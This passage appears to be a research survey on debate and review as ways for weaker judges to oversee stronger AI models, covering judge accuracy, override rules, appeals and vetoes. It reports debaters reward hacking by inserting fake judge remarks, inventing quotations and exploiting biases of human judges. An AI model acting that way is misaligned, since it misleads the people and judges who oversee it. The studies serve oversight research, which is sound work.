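| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
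| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows: both logic pairs, the larger Qwen pair on code and on maths, and gpt-oss on maths. The last is a weak success, because consultancy's one-sided defence made the gpt-oss judge worse at maths than it was with the answer alone, and debate only brought it back to that level.

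On the logic puzzles, the one-sided defence given in consultancy made both correct and incorrect solutions more convincing to the judge. When Gemini 3 Flash saw only the answer, it rejected a correct solution on 10.8% of the puzzles and accepted an incorrect one on 13.3%. After consultancy, wrongful rejections fell to 0.8% but wrongful acceptances rose to 18.3%. With a critic present, the judge wrongly accepted 8.3% and wrongly rejected none. Wrongful acceptances matter most when the verdicts are used for training, because they reward the model for producing bad solutions.

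A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 favours judges that answer yes and no about equally often, so debate could raise the score without making the judge more perceptive. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracies, which also favoured debate. Debate raised accuracy over consultancy by about 11 points on both logic pairs and by 7.6 points on code with the larger Qwen pair. The two gains in maths were more modest, at 2.5 and 5.0 points.

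The commenter also objected that a critic that is allowed to agree is part of an elaborate grading system, and that a test of debate needs an opponent that is trying to win. The researchers accepted that their debate is not adversarial. Their results show how much an honest second opinion helps a weak judge, but not how the judge would cope with a debater trying to mislead it.

Any such test also needs a correct answer key. In an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, after debate judges accepted 90% of the programs labelled wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tasks, finding problems in 646 of the 1,140, including a test that required three files in one place to have the same name. Some of the programs that failed the tests did what the task asked.

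### What the judge does with a critique

On code and logic tasks, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the two critic-judge pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at this.

One programming problem was to find the smallest number of points needed to block a grid, given a number *n*. For *n* = 0, the correct output is 1, but the submitted program printed 4. The critic pointed out that the program failed on this input. The gpt-oss judge incorrectly stated that the program had a special case for *n* = 0 and accepted it with 99% confidence.

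The larger Qwen pair handled a problem about building trees much better. With only the program to go on, the judge re-ran the examples from the problem statement and approved faulty code. When a critic objected that the program accepted impossible inputs, the judge worked through a three-node tree of its own and found the error.

To measure this difference, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts and mark whether each correct verdict rested on the judge's own checking. In the three pairs that gained, 78% to 100% of correct verdicts did. The gpt-oss judge checked 67% to 82% of the time without a critic but 16% to 31% with one, so the critic seems to have replaced the judge's own checking. No human verified a sample of these labels. The three pairs that gained were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the pattern.

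The gain from debate also depends on how badly the judge does without a critic. When the researchers replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the same 122B model that played the debaters, the judge's score on code rose from 0.692 to 0.805 after consultancy but barely changed after debate, so the advantage of debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Even with the smaller judge, about half of the 14 points came from prompting it to distrust the proposer's defence, which led it to reject good solutions when no critic was present. With a simpler prompt, the advantage was 7.3 points.

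Giving the judge two independent consultants made no clear difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's score by 5.6 points, so extra text alone did not produce the gain.

### When the critic is wrong

A judge that improves with a good critic may also do worse with a bad one. Elasky and colleagues split the judge's recall, the share of cases it identifies correctly, by whether the critic was right.

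| Debaters / judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

They suspect that the judges are mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. That is probably too harsh, because a judge that always copied the critic would score zero in the last column. Some of the drop also comes from question difficulty, since critics make more mistakes on hard questions and a weak judge would do worse on those even without a critic. Separating the two effects would require the judge's recall on the same questions without a critic, which the post doesn't give.

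The suspicion has some support, though. In the pairs that gained from debate, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so a program that repeated the critic's opinion would have scored about the same. The larger Qwen judge checked almost every verdict that turned out to be correct, yet its recall fell the most when the critic was wrong. Checking a sound objection is easier than finding the flaw in an unsound one, and some flaws are hard to spot. On code, critics wrongly rejected between 3% and 11% of all solutions, often after tracing the program step by step but skipping a line.

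### Whether another rebuttal helps

In these experiments, nearly all of the debate's effect came from the critic's opening statement. Adding the later arguments changed between 1% and 6% of verdicts in the three pairs that gained on code and logic, and did not make the judge more accurate. It also raised the cost, which for the Opus models went from about $0.76 per puzzle with a single critique to about $1.55 with a full debate.

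Further argument could still help a judge that is too weak to check a critique. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests this while the debaters are learning and can adapt to the judge. One Gemini model plays both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge, a smaller model that doesn't learn, votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob gets the rest.

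When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to win votes without solving more problems, which researchers call reward hacking. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained fake remarks from the judge or Bob. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With Bob, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%.

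The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Adding a third turn, in which Alice answered Bob, made this judge's verdicts more reliable throughout training. Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been in two-turn debates before the normal judge, so the rebuttal made up for much of the judge's weakness. The verdicts were still less accurate than the normal judge's. With the normal judge, preliminary runs showed no benefit from the third turn, consistent with the results of Elasky and colleagues.

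In debates before the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question, and Alice replied with accusations in capital letters. The third turn may have helped partly by letting a correct solver deny a false accusation.

Bob could also win by writing more, because the judge favoured long answers. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew until he won almost every debate. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 150 words, which kept the game balanced but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error.

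### Contest or cooperation

If competition teaches debaters to bluff, it may be better to ask them to cooperate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a result about cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. When two debaters care only about winning, in one possible equilibrium both argue the same way whatever the truth is. A sensible judge then ignores them and does no better than it would alone. This is a worst case, and better equilibria can exist. The theorem of Irving and colleagues avoids the problem by assuming that the judge can verify the last step of the argument.

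Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of debate for finding mistakes in GPT-4's responses. In competitive debate, each debater defends an assigned verdict. In consensus-seeking debate, the debaters revise until they agree. In collaborative debate, each debater supplies evidence the other has missed, concedes the other's good points and lists weaknesses in its own claims, while a program checks that quotations match the source. The judge was the same model as one of the debaters, so the experiment tests the style of debate more than a gap in knowledge between judge and debaters.

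The measure was F2, a score out of 100 that penalises a missed mistake more heavily than a false alarm. Over ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B as the debaters and GPT-4o-mini also as the judge, competitive debate scored 62.1, consensus-seeking debate 82.1 and collaborative debate 83.5. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0. When its partner was the weaker Mistral Small, collaborative debate scored 79.4, which was lower than GPT-4o-mini's score alone.

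F2 is lenient towards a model that finds fault everywhere: if six responses in ten contained a mistake, flagging every response would score 88. But a measure that weighs precision and recall equally gave the same ranking, with competitive debate far behind and the other two almost level. Changing the judge moved competitive debate's average F2 by 22.9 points, compared with 0.03 for collaborative debate.

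Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, took their procedure from human mediation:

1. Two strong models, the consultants, each give an answer and an argument.
2. Each looks for the crux, meaning the premise or step on which their arguments part ways.
3. Each revises its confidence, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They stop when they agree, or after five rounds.
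5. A weaker judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

In the comparison contest, the consultants had to defend their first answers throughout, so the judge always had to settle a disagreement. The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two consultants had started with the right answer.

| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
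| Contest | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who never interact | 57.0% |
| Cooperative procedure | 62.1% |
| The more accurate consultant alone | 64.6% |

Since one of the two answers was always right, choosing between them at random would score 50%. The judge learned nothing useful from the contest about which consultant to believe. The cooperative procedure did much better, but still fell short of always accepting the better consultant's answer. That option requires knowing in advance which consultant is better, which a developer could find out with test questions.

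The judge contributed little to this success. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted their shared answer in 605 of the 607 debates that Jiang and colleagues checked for this. Accuracy therefore depended on which consultant changed its answer. When paired with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o switched to its partner's answer in about 86% of its decisions, whether or not that answer was right. On the hardest set of questions, the judge was right only about 38% of the time after these two debated, compared with about 57% when they advised it separately.

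Cooperation also removes the protection that a contest is meant to provide. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honest and follow instructions. If a dishonest consultant persuades the other, the judge sees two experts agree and has no objection to examine. With stronger judges, the contest did about three points better than cooperation. A judge that can follow an argument seems to gain something from hearing both sides.

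### What sways human judges

A University of Buenos Aires study of 507 people, described in Perfil's *Cuando las máquinas con IA discuten entre si* (2026), found that debate helps people more consistently than it helps AI judges. The researchers wrote pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technical topics, one true and one false, and two models defended them over three rounds. The share of people who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Hearing a single consultant brought no improvement. When the researchers combined people's votes and weighted them by confidence, the result rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

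People started out less accurate than guessing (50%), so many of the false statements must have sounded more plausible than the true ones. Debate raised their accuracy, but individual judges still ended up only moderately better than chance. Among the AI judges, which included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, some improved, some didn't change and some got worse. In groups of similar models, those that started with the right answer were more likely to switch than those that started with the wrong one.

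Human judges are also open to manipulation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models debate who committed the crime in four detective stories. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness of human judgment, using extra length, professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim to anchor the reader. In some debates they rewrote the side that accused the real culprit, and in others they rewrote the opposing side. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit.

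The rewriting shifted choices towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, so the experiment can't show which technique works best. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. Because of this selection, the average is a poor guide to the effect of clumsy rhetoric and a better guide to the effect of rhetoric a model might learn if its training rewarded it for winning.

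Only 30% of participants who read a manipulated debate could tell which side had received the treatment. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for those who couldn't tell. Participants who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, although this may be because they were more careful readers.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more than rhetoric. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story used only one order, with the truthful side first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories in which it spoke first may just have been easier. A fair test would run every story in both orders, as D3 does with its pairs of texts.

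### What AI judges do with the material they receive

A judge can reach a correct ruling by weighing the arguments or by siding with the majority. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, distinguish the two by changing one property of the material and observing how the ruling changes. They put eight models in three senior roles based on real institutions. Every model could read the underlying paper, case record or evidence, so the test is more about how a judge reaches a ruling than how much it knows.

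In the first role, the models chaired peer review for 118 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Each paper had three vague reviews arguing against the conference's actual decision and one detailed review arguing for it. The chairs sided with the vague majority in 48% of cases, with rates ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3.

Some of those chairs would have reached the same decision without any reviews. When the models read only the paper, their decision differed from the real one 31% of the time. The majority therefore raised that rate by about 17 percentage points on average, with no increase for Claude Opus 5 and a 47-point increase for GLM-5.3. Removing the reviewers' numerical scores made almost no difference, so the chairs were responding to the number of reviews on each side.

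A second chair then read everything again and issued the final decision. Without special instructions, it followed the first chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. Adding a second judge to a debate may achieve little if that judge starts from the first one's conclusion.

The second role was a Supreme Court judge. One lawyer's argument contained a planted false statement about the case's history, while the file contained the correct record. Only 2.9% of rulings repeated the error, which is reassuring, although the judges may have remembered some of these famous cases. Without special instructions, they corrected the error in only 9% of rulings.

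In the third role, the models wrote a parliamentary report from witnesses' evidence. The evidence included two key claims, each with two limitations, such as a small sample. When the reports cited one of these claims, they left out both limitations 47% of the time. Human annotators who applied the same test disagreed widely, with estimates from 14% to 85%, so the 47% figure is more useful for comparing models than as an absolute rate. A mediator that drafts a synthesis could similarly drop the qualification from a debater's answer, turning "Saturn, according to a count from last year" into "Saturn".

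Xie and colleagues also tried stating each role's duties in the prompt. Chairs then followed the vague majority in 28% of cases instead of 48%, and reports dropped both limitations from 33% of cited claims instead of 47%. But the instruction to decide independently also made chairs less likely to follow a majority that was detailed and agreed with the real decision, which they did 91% of the time instead of 99%.

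General ability was a poor predictor of a model's performance in these roles. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on an independent capability index but last on the combined score for the three roles, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked sixth on the index and third in the roles. A developer choosing a judge would learn more from planting a vague majority or a false fact in a few test debates than from checking the model's benchmark scores.

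## Experiments on who may overrule whom

A reviewer's mistakes do harm only if its opinion can change the outcome. Ali measures how much that power matters by replaying each written review under two different rules.

### One review under two rules

In Ali's experiments, a reviewer checks a proposal that picks one of seven options. The proposal should pick the best option that satisfies a fixed constraint. In the main set of tasks, the options are policies, and seven imaginary citizens each have a preferred policy. The constraint protects one citizen by requiring that the chosen policy not lie too far from that citizen's preference. Of the policies that meet this constraint, the correct one has the smallest weighted total distance from all seven citizens' preferences.

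For each of 96 tasks, Ali wrote three proposals: the correct policy, one that violated the constraint, and one that complied with it but was suboptimal. The reviewer saw one proposal at a time and used a form to name the proposed option, give the figures relevant to the constraint, state whether the proposal violated it, and recommend an option, with the same kinds of figures for that option.

Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation, which may be to keep the proposal, becomes the decision whenever a program can read the form. Under the evidence gate, the program also checks the form against the task data, and the proposal stands unless the form correctly shows both a violation and a compliant replacement.

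Ali used two open models small enough to run on a personal computer, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. With each model, broad override turned 85 of the 96 correct proposals into incorrect ones, while the gate kept all 96. When the proposal broke the constraint, both rules led to the best policy equally often. When the proposal was compliant but suboptimal, broad override reached the best policy in two cases with Qwen and six with Mistral, and the gate blocked all eight improvements.

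In a second set of 96 tasks, the options were portfolios of public projects. A portfolio had to stay within a budget and serve enough of a protected group, and the correct one offered the greatest total benefit. The reviewers were much better at improving these proposals. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the final decision was the best option under the gate than under broad override.

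| Tasks | Reviewer | Correct proposal | Violation | Compliant but suboptimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Policies | Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolios | Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolios | Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

The plus and minus signs in the columns for correct and suboptimal proposals follow from the rules, because a gate that never changes a compliant proposal can't spoil a correct one or improve a suboptimal one. The experiment's findings are therefore the sizes of these effects, which depend on the reviewer's skill.

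On the policy tasks, that skill was very low. Qwen's reviews led to the best policy in 23 of 288 cases, while choosing among the seven options at random would have done so in about 41. In an earlier version, only one policy satisfied the constraint, so the reviewer didn't have to compare totals. In that version, broad override spoiled only eight of 96 correct proposals with Qwen and five with Mistral. The 85 spoiled proposals come from a task that was too hard for the reviewers, so they shouldn't be taken as typical of review.

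The gate also kept more decisions within the constraint, because broad override sometimes replaced a compliant proposal with one that broke the constraint. With equal numbers of the three kinds of proposal, the gate raised compliance on portfolios by 28.5 points with Qwen and 4.2 with Mistral. This could justify a gate that blocks many improvements where exceeding a budget is much worse than missing the best option.

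### How the mix of proposals decides the winner

Neither rule is better for every mix of proposals. If *c*, *v* and *s* are the shares of proposals that are correct, violating and suboptimal, the gate's average effect is the sum of its three effects, each weighted by its share. For Qwen on portfolios, that is

59.4*c* − 2.1*v* − 51.0*s*

To find where the two rules break even, leave out violations, so that *s* = 1 − *c*:

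59.4*c* − 51.0(1 − *c*) = 0

110.4*c* = 51.0

*c* = 46.2%

With Qwen, the gate gives more optimal decisions than broad override if more than 46.2% of the compliant proposals are correct, and fewer if the share is lower. The threshold is close to one half because the gate gains about as much by protecting a correct proposal as it loses by blocking a change to a suboptimal one. For Mistral, which was better at improving portfolios, the threshold is 68.3%. On the policy tasks, where neither model could improve much, it is only 2.3% for Qwen and 6.6% for Mistral.

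The same upstream agent could therefore need different rules for different reviewers. If half of its portfolio proposals were correct, a fifth broke a constraint and the rest were suboptimal, the gate would raise the share of optimal decisions by 14 percentage points with Qwen as reviewer and lower it by about 6 with Mistral.

Ali also had each model write its own proposals for the 96 policy tasks and then review them in a separate call. Qwen produced 8 correct proposals, 14 violations and 74 suboptimal proposals, and Mistral produced 4, 3 and 89. The share of compliant proposals that were correct was 9.8% for Qwen, above its threshold, and 4.3% for Mistral, below its threshold. The formula predicts that the gate gains about six points with Qwen and loses about two with Mistral. The measured effects were +6.3 and −2.1 points, although the loss with Mistral amounts to two proposals and could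 be chance.

Compared with having no reviewer, Qwen's broad override corrected two decisions and spoiled seven. With the gate, Qwen corrected one and spoiled none. Mistral's broad override corrected six and spoiled four, and its gate neither corrected nor spoiled any. Most of the suboptimal proposals were for the policy closest to the protected citizen, as if protecting that citizen were the whole task.

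To use the formula, a developer has to know how often the upstream agent is right and how the reviewer treats each kind of proposal. Measuring both requires test cases with known answers. Ali's thresholds apply only to these models and tasks.

### Retain, replace or escalate

The original form always asked for a recommendation, which may have encouraged the reviewers to change proposals. Ali therefore repeated 48 of the policy tasks with an extra field, in which the reviewer had to choose whether to retain the proposal, replace it, or escalate because it couldn't verify the comparison. A proposal now changed only if the reviewer chose to replace it. The table gives the results under broad override, out of 48 in each row.

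| Result | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals kept | 48 | 0 |
| Violations replaced with a compliant policy | 27 | 47 |
| Suboptimal proposals replaced with the best policy | 0 | 30 |
| Suboptimal proposals replaced with a violation | 0 | 5 |

The new field solved the problem for Qwen, which kept every correct proposal, but Qwen also kept every suboptimal one and 19 of the 48 violations. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals, and three of its replacements broke the constraint. With the original form, it had kept about a tenth of the correct proposals on the same tasks, so the option to retain them made its performance worse. Neither model escalated in any of its 144 reviews.

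Adding the evidence gate did not change Qwen's results here. For Mistral, it preserved all 48 correct proposals and prevented the five new violations, but also blocked the 30 improvements. By the same calculation as before, Mistral's gate would produce more optimal decisions if at least 38.5% of the compliant proposals were correct.

These results come from two small models, artificial tasks with seven options, and a two-agent arrangement. The tasks also suit the gate unusually well, because a program has all the data it needs to check the constraint. That program could also find the violations, leaving a model only to propose replacements. Ali suggests, but hasn't tested, a mixed rule in which the reviewer can act alone on violations that a program can check, while other improvements go to a vote or a human.

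### The power to demand a revision

In open-ended work such as report writing, there is usually no list of options to choose from, and a reviewer sends the work back instead of replacing it. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested the power to send work back, using business reports about 43 laptops. A researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager worked on each report. The team wrote two reports on each laptop, one under a manager that could reject work and order up to two revisions, and one under a manager that could only comment. The models, the data and the other agents' prompts stayed the same.

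Five models scored the finished reports and rated those written under the advisory manager slightly more useful (4.72 out of 5, against 4.62) and slightly clearer. Giving the manager binding authority also raised token use by 51.5%.

The difference seems to have arisen during the revisions that the manager ordered. Before any revision, the writer's drafts were about as hedged and as long as the reports written under the advisory manager. When the manager ordered a revision, the writer typically kept 88% of the text and added qualifications, using about two more words such as "may" and "could" per thousand. In the 11 cases where the manager never used its power, the reports were no worse.

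A tenth of a point is a small difference, and it may appear only in AI judges' scores. Two people who compared 20 pairs of reports preferred the advisory version about half the time, in 21 of their 39 choices, excluding ties. Some of the added qualifications may have been justified. The managers also differed in more than authority. The one with binding authority read the team's entire work after each step, while the advisory manager read only the latest contribution.

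Agachan and colleagues recommend forcing a revision only when a checkable test has failed, a rule broadly similar to Ali's gate. Their experiment doesn't test this rule, because a program could check only the laptops' specifications in the reports, and 85 of the 86 reports already had them all right.

### Refusing a mediator's proposal

A coordinator with binding power can also follow the wrong agent. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), orchestrators acted on a risky answer in 48% to 100% of the runs where another agent contradicted it, depending on the system. Letting debaters refuse a coordinator's decision is a possible but uncommon check. Motger and colleagues' classification of designs by who decides had no category for debaters that overrule a judge.

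There appear to be no published experiments in which debaters overrule a mediator and researchers score the results against correct answers. The closest studies measure whether debaters accept a proposal, without being able to say whether they should. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, studied moral dilemmas with three agents: one spoke for the person making the decision, one for the person most affected, and one for a third party. One dilemma concerned a whistleblower at a drug company. The full procedure works like this:

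1. Each agent describes the situation from its own point of view, including who is affected and what remains uncertain.
2. The agents rebut one another and restate their positions.
3. A moderator writes one synthesis. Each agent accepts it, accepts it with a modification, or rejects it.
4. The moderator writes a second proposal that addresses the requested modifications, and each agent votes to accept or reject it.

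In the third step, no agent rejected the synthesis outright, but the three agents never all accepted it as written, because each wanted a different change. In the fourth step, all three accepted the revised proposal in 78 of 82 debates (95.1%). By comparison, only 6% of debates ended in full agreement when the agents argued without a moderator's proposal and had to choose from a fixed list of actions.

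The rise from 0% to 95.1% has two possible causes. The second proposal addressed nearly all of the requested changes, but the second vote also removed the option of accepting with a modification, so an agent that still wanted a small change had to accept or reject the whole proposal. Putting the original synthesis to the same yes-or-no vote would show how much the revision contributed, but Cooper and Velásquez don't report such a test. The 95.1% figure excludes 18 of the 100 planned debates, which produced no synthesis to vote on.

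The four rejections, out of 246 votes, came from agents whose side the proposal harmed, such as one that spoke for future pedestrians in a dilemma about self-driving cars. Cooper and Velásquez suggest passing such objections to a human. A refusal is then useful for identifying who objects, but it doesn't let that agent impose an alternative.

The choice of moderator made little difference. All three agents accepted in 44 of 50 debates with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as moderator, compared with 36 of 40 with GPT-4o mini. In a further 60 debates on everyday dilemmas, 22 groups agreed without needing a final vote, and 35 of the other 38 agreed in that vote. The paper reports this as 100% "combined convergence", but by its own counts there was full agreement in 57 of 60 debates, or 95%.

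How often debaters refuse also depends on how researchers instruct them. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, models play the parties in 330 real civil disputes from China, and a settlement succeeds only if every party accepts it. Without special instructions, 82% succeeded. The rate fell to 29% when one party had instructions to compete and to 11% when all did. Instructions to compromise raised it to 99%.

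A high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the mediator did well. In the same simulation, the mediator's preliminary proposals cited only about 30% of the legal provisions that experts listed for the cases. When all parties were instructed to accommodate one another, 97% of settlements succeeded, but the parties reported slightly less satisfaction than without those instructions.

Results on questions with known answers also give some reason for caution about refusal. When Kaesberg and colleagues let agents contest their own group's answer, the objections didn't improve accuracy. That experiment had no mediator, so it can't show whether debaters would spot a mediator's mistakes better than their own.

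### A veto that gives way to the majority

Some designs give one debater a veto over the group. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, describes a panel of three copies of GPT-5.5 that decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. A skeptic looks for contradictions and gaps, a defender accepts paraphrases and direct inferences, and a domain expert checks that the evidence covers the whole claim. After two rounds, a program combines their verdicts and tries its rules in a fixed order. Apart from special cases, the order is:

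1. If at least two agents say "supported", the output is "supported".
2. If at least two say "unsupported", the output is "unsupported".
3. If the vote is split, the skeptic can veto the claim, which makes the output "unsupported".
4. Otherwise, the program abstains.

The program applies the majority rules first, so the skeptic can't overturn two agents that both accept a claim. Its veto matters only when neither verdict has two votes, for example when the skeptic rejects the claim, the defender accepts it and the expert abstains. The program would otherwise abstain in such cases, so the veto can only turn an abstention into a rejection.

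This order wastes some of the skeptic's independence, because when the defender and the expert accept the same unsupported claim, their votes decide the outcome before the program considers the veto. Across six collections of claims, the defender's and the expert's errors correlated at between 0.67 and 0.93, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. The skeptic's errors were less correlated with the defender's on two of the collections, at 0.29 on claims from Wikipedia and 0.38 on scientific claims.

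Moving the veto to the top of the list wouldn't necessarily help. Ji tried eight sets of prompts on 120 examples, and 49 came out wrong every time. In 40 of those, the evidence supported the claim but the panel failed to recognise it. A skeptic with more power to reject claims would probably add to these errors. In the most successful change to the skeptic's prompt, Ji told it not to reject valid paraphrases, but also to reject unsupported claims instead of abstaining. Accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.2%, and all seven newly correct answers replaced abstentions. This gain could be chance, since Ji had tried seven alternatives. Ji didn't measure the veto's effect in its present position or an earlier one.

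### Objections and appeals

An appeal lets an agent challenge a ruling without being able to block or replace it. Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction*, include one in a simulation of Chinese criminal courts, which predicts the charges, the relevant laws and the sentence:

1. A chief judge issues a judgment based on a summary of the facts, the relevant laws and similar cases.
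2. The defendant accepts the judgment or objects. An objection is valid only if it differs enough from the judgment and the case file supports it strongly enough.
3. A legal counsel adds laws and arguments to the valid objections and files an appeal.
4. The system scores how well the facts and the law support each argument, then averages the scores.
5. If the average reaches a threshold, the agents repeat the fact-finding and the legal research, and the same chief judge issues a final judgment. Otherwise the first judgment stands.

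Like Ali's evidence gate, this procedure requires more than disagreement before anything can change. But the scores are estimates of how well one text supports another, so persuasive wording may still affect them. Averaging the scores also means that adding a weak argument can make an otherwise successful appeal fail. If the threshold is 0.6 and the defendant's only argument scores 0.7, the appeal succeeds. If the counsel adds an argument that scores 0.4, the average falls to 0.55 and the appeal fails.

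With GPT-4o, the full system predicted the charges correctly in 88.2% of cases, compared with 77.3% without collaboration between agents. With the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 61.8% and 60.4%. Kang and colleagues removed all of the collaboration at once, so these comparisons don't show whether the appeal helped. Kang and colleagues also don't report how many judgments an appeal changed, or how many of those changes were right.

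Only the defendant can appeal in this system, and no agent plays the prosecutor. An overly harsh judgment may get a second hearing, but nobody has a reason to challenge one that is too lenient. A debate in which only one side can appeal would similarly favor that side.

### Overturning a majority

The best measurements of overrides on questions with known answers come from Minority Sentinel, the classifier that He and colleagues trained to decide when a lone dissenter should prevail. In their debates, the dissenter was right in 175 of 686 splits. For each split, the classifier receives 22 features of the debate:

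- Ten describe how the agents argued, such as how often they changed position and how often they endorsed each side's reasoning.
- Four describe the voting, such as how many different answers the agents gave at the start.
- Eight come from GPT-4o, which reads the debate without knowing the answer. It notes, for example, whether the dissenter found an error in the majority's case, and scores each side's reasoning from 1 to 5.

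The classifier combines many small decision trees to estimate the probability that the dissenter is right. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for overturning the vote on each of their six question sets, requiring that at least 95% of correct majority votes be left unchanged.

The system overturned 48 votes, 39 of them correctly (a precision of 81.2%), which raised overall accuracy from 74.3% to 76.0%. A perfect classifier would have reached 84.3%. He and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the power to overturn votes, by having it read each debate and rule for one side.

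| Who decides | Right dissenters backed (of 175) | Wrong dissenters backed (of 511) | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +30 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −24 |
| Always the dissenter | 175 | 511 | −336 |

The judge rescued more right answers than the classifier did, but it replaced even more right answers with wrong ones. It had some ability to tell the dissenters apart, since it backed 40% of those who were right and 18% of those who were wrong. But wrong dissenters were almost three times as common, so it made more bad overrides than good ones.

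As with Ali's reviewers, the outcome depends on how often the original decision is right. At the same rates, GPT-4o would break even if dissenters were right in about 31.5% of splits, but here they were right in 25.5%. On one set of common-sense questions, dissenters were right in 47.0% of splits, so a judge with these rates would have gained more correct answers than it lost, though its actual rates on that set may have differed.

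He and colleagues attribute the judge's losses to blind spots that it shares with the debaters. This is plausible, but their comparison doesn't establish it, because they used correct answers to tune the classifier's thresholds and did no such tuning for the judge. A judge that stated its confidence and overturned the majority only above a tuned threshold might also have produced a net gain. The classifier also depends partly on GPT-4o, which supplies eight of its features, although removing them reduced its gain only from 1.71 to 1.43 points.

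The measured gain is probably somewhat too high, because He and colleagues chose each threshold using the same predictions they used to calculate the gain. With the best single threshold for all six sets, the gain was 1.08 points. The gain also varied widely between sets. All 11 overrides on school mathematics were correct, and a set of questions about pronouns had only one override. Seven of the nine wrong overrides were on science and technology questions.

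In six of the nine, the majority had argued reasonably, but the mistaken dissenter behaved much like a correct one by holding its position, sounding confident or seeming to bring independent arguments. The classifier learned which behaviour tends to go with right answers in debates among GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models may argue differently, so a developer would have to retrain the classifier on debates with known answers. It also needs a dissenter that holds out to the end, but in *From Debate to Decision* (2026), 469 of the 1,963 questions that began in disagreement (23.9%) ended in a unanimous wrong answer.

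## Experiments that plant faulty or hostile agents

The experiments on override rules relied on mistakes the models made on their own. Researchers can also plant mistakes by adding a weak, sabotaged or hostile agent to a group. Because they know which agent is bad, they can trace how its errors reach the final answer.

### Weak but honest debaters

A debater can lower a group's accuracy without being instructed to be hostile. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed groups of three from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Alone, these models scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU. A majority vote after two rounds of debate was less accurate than a majority vote on the first answers in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and question set, including all ten on common-sense questions.

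The table gives accuracy before and after debate for four of the groups.

| Group | Common sense | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

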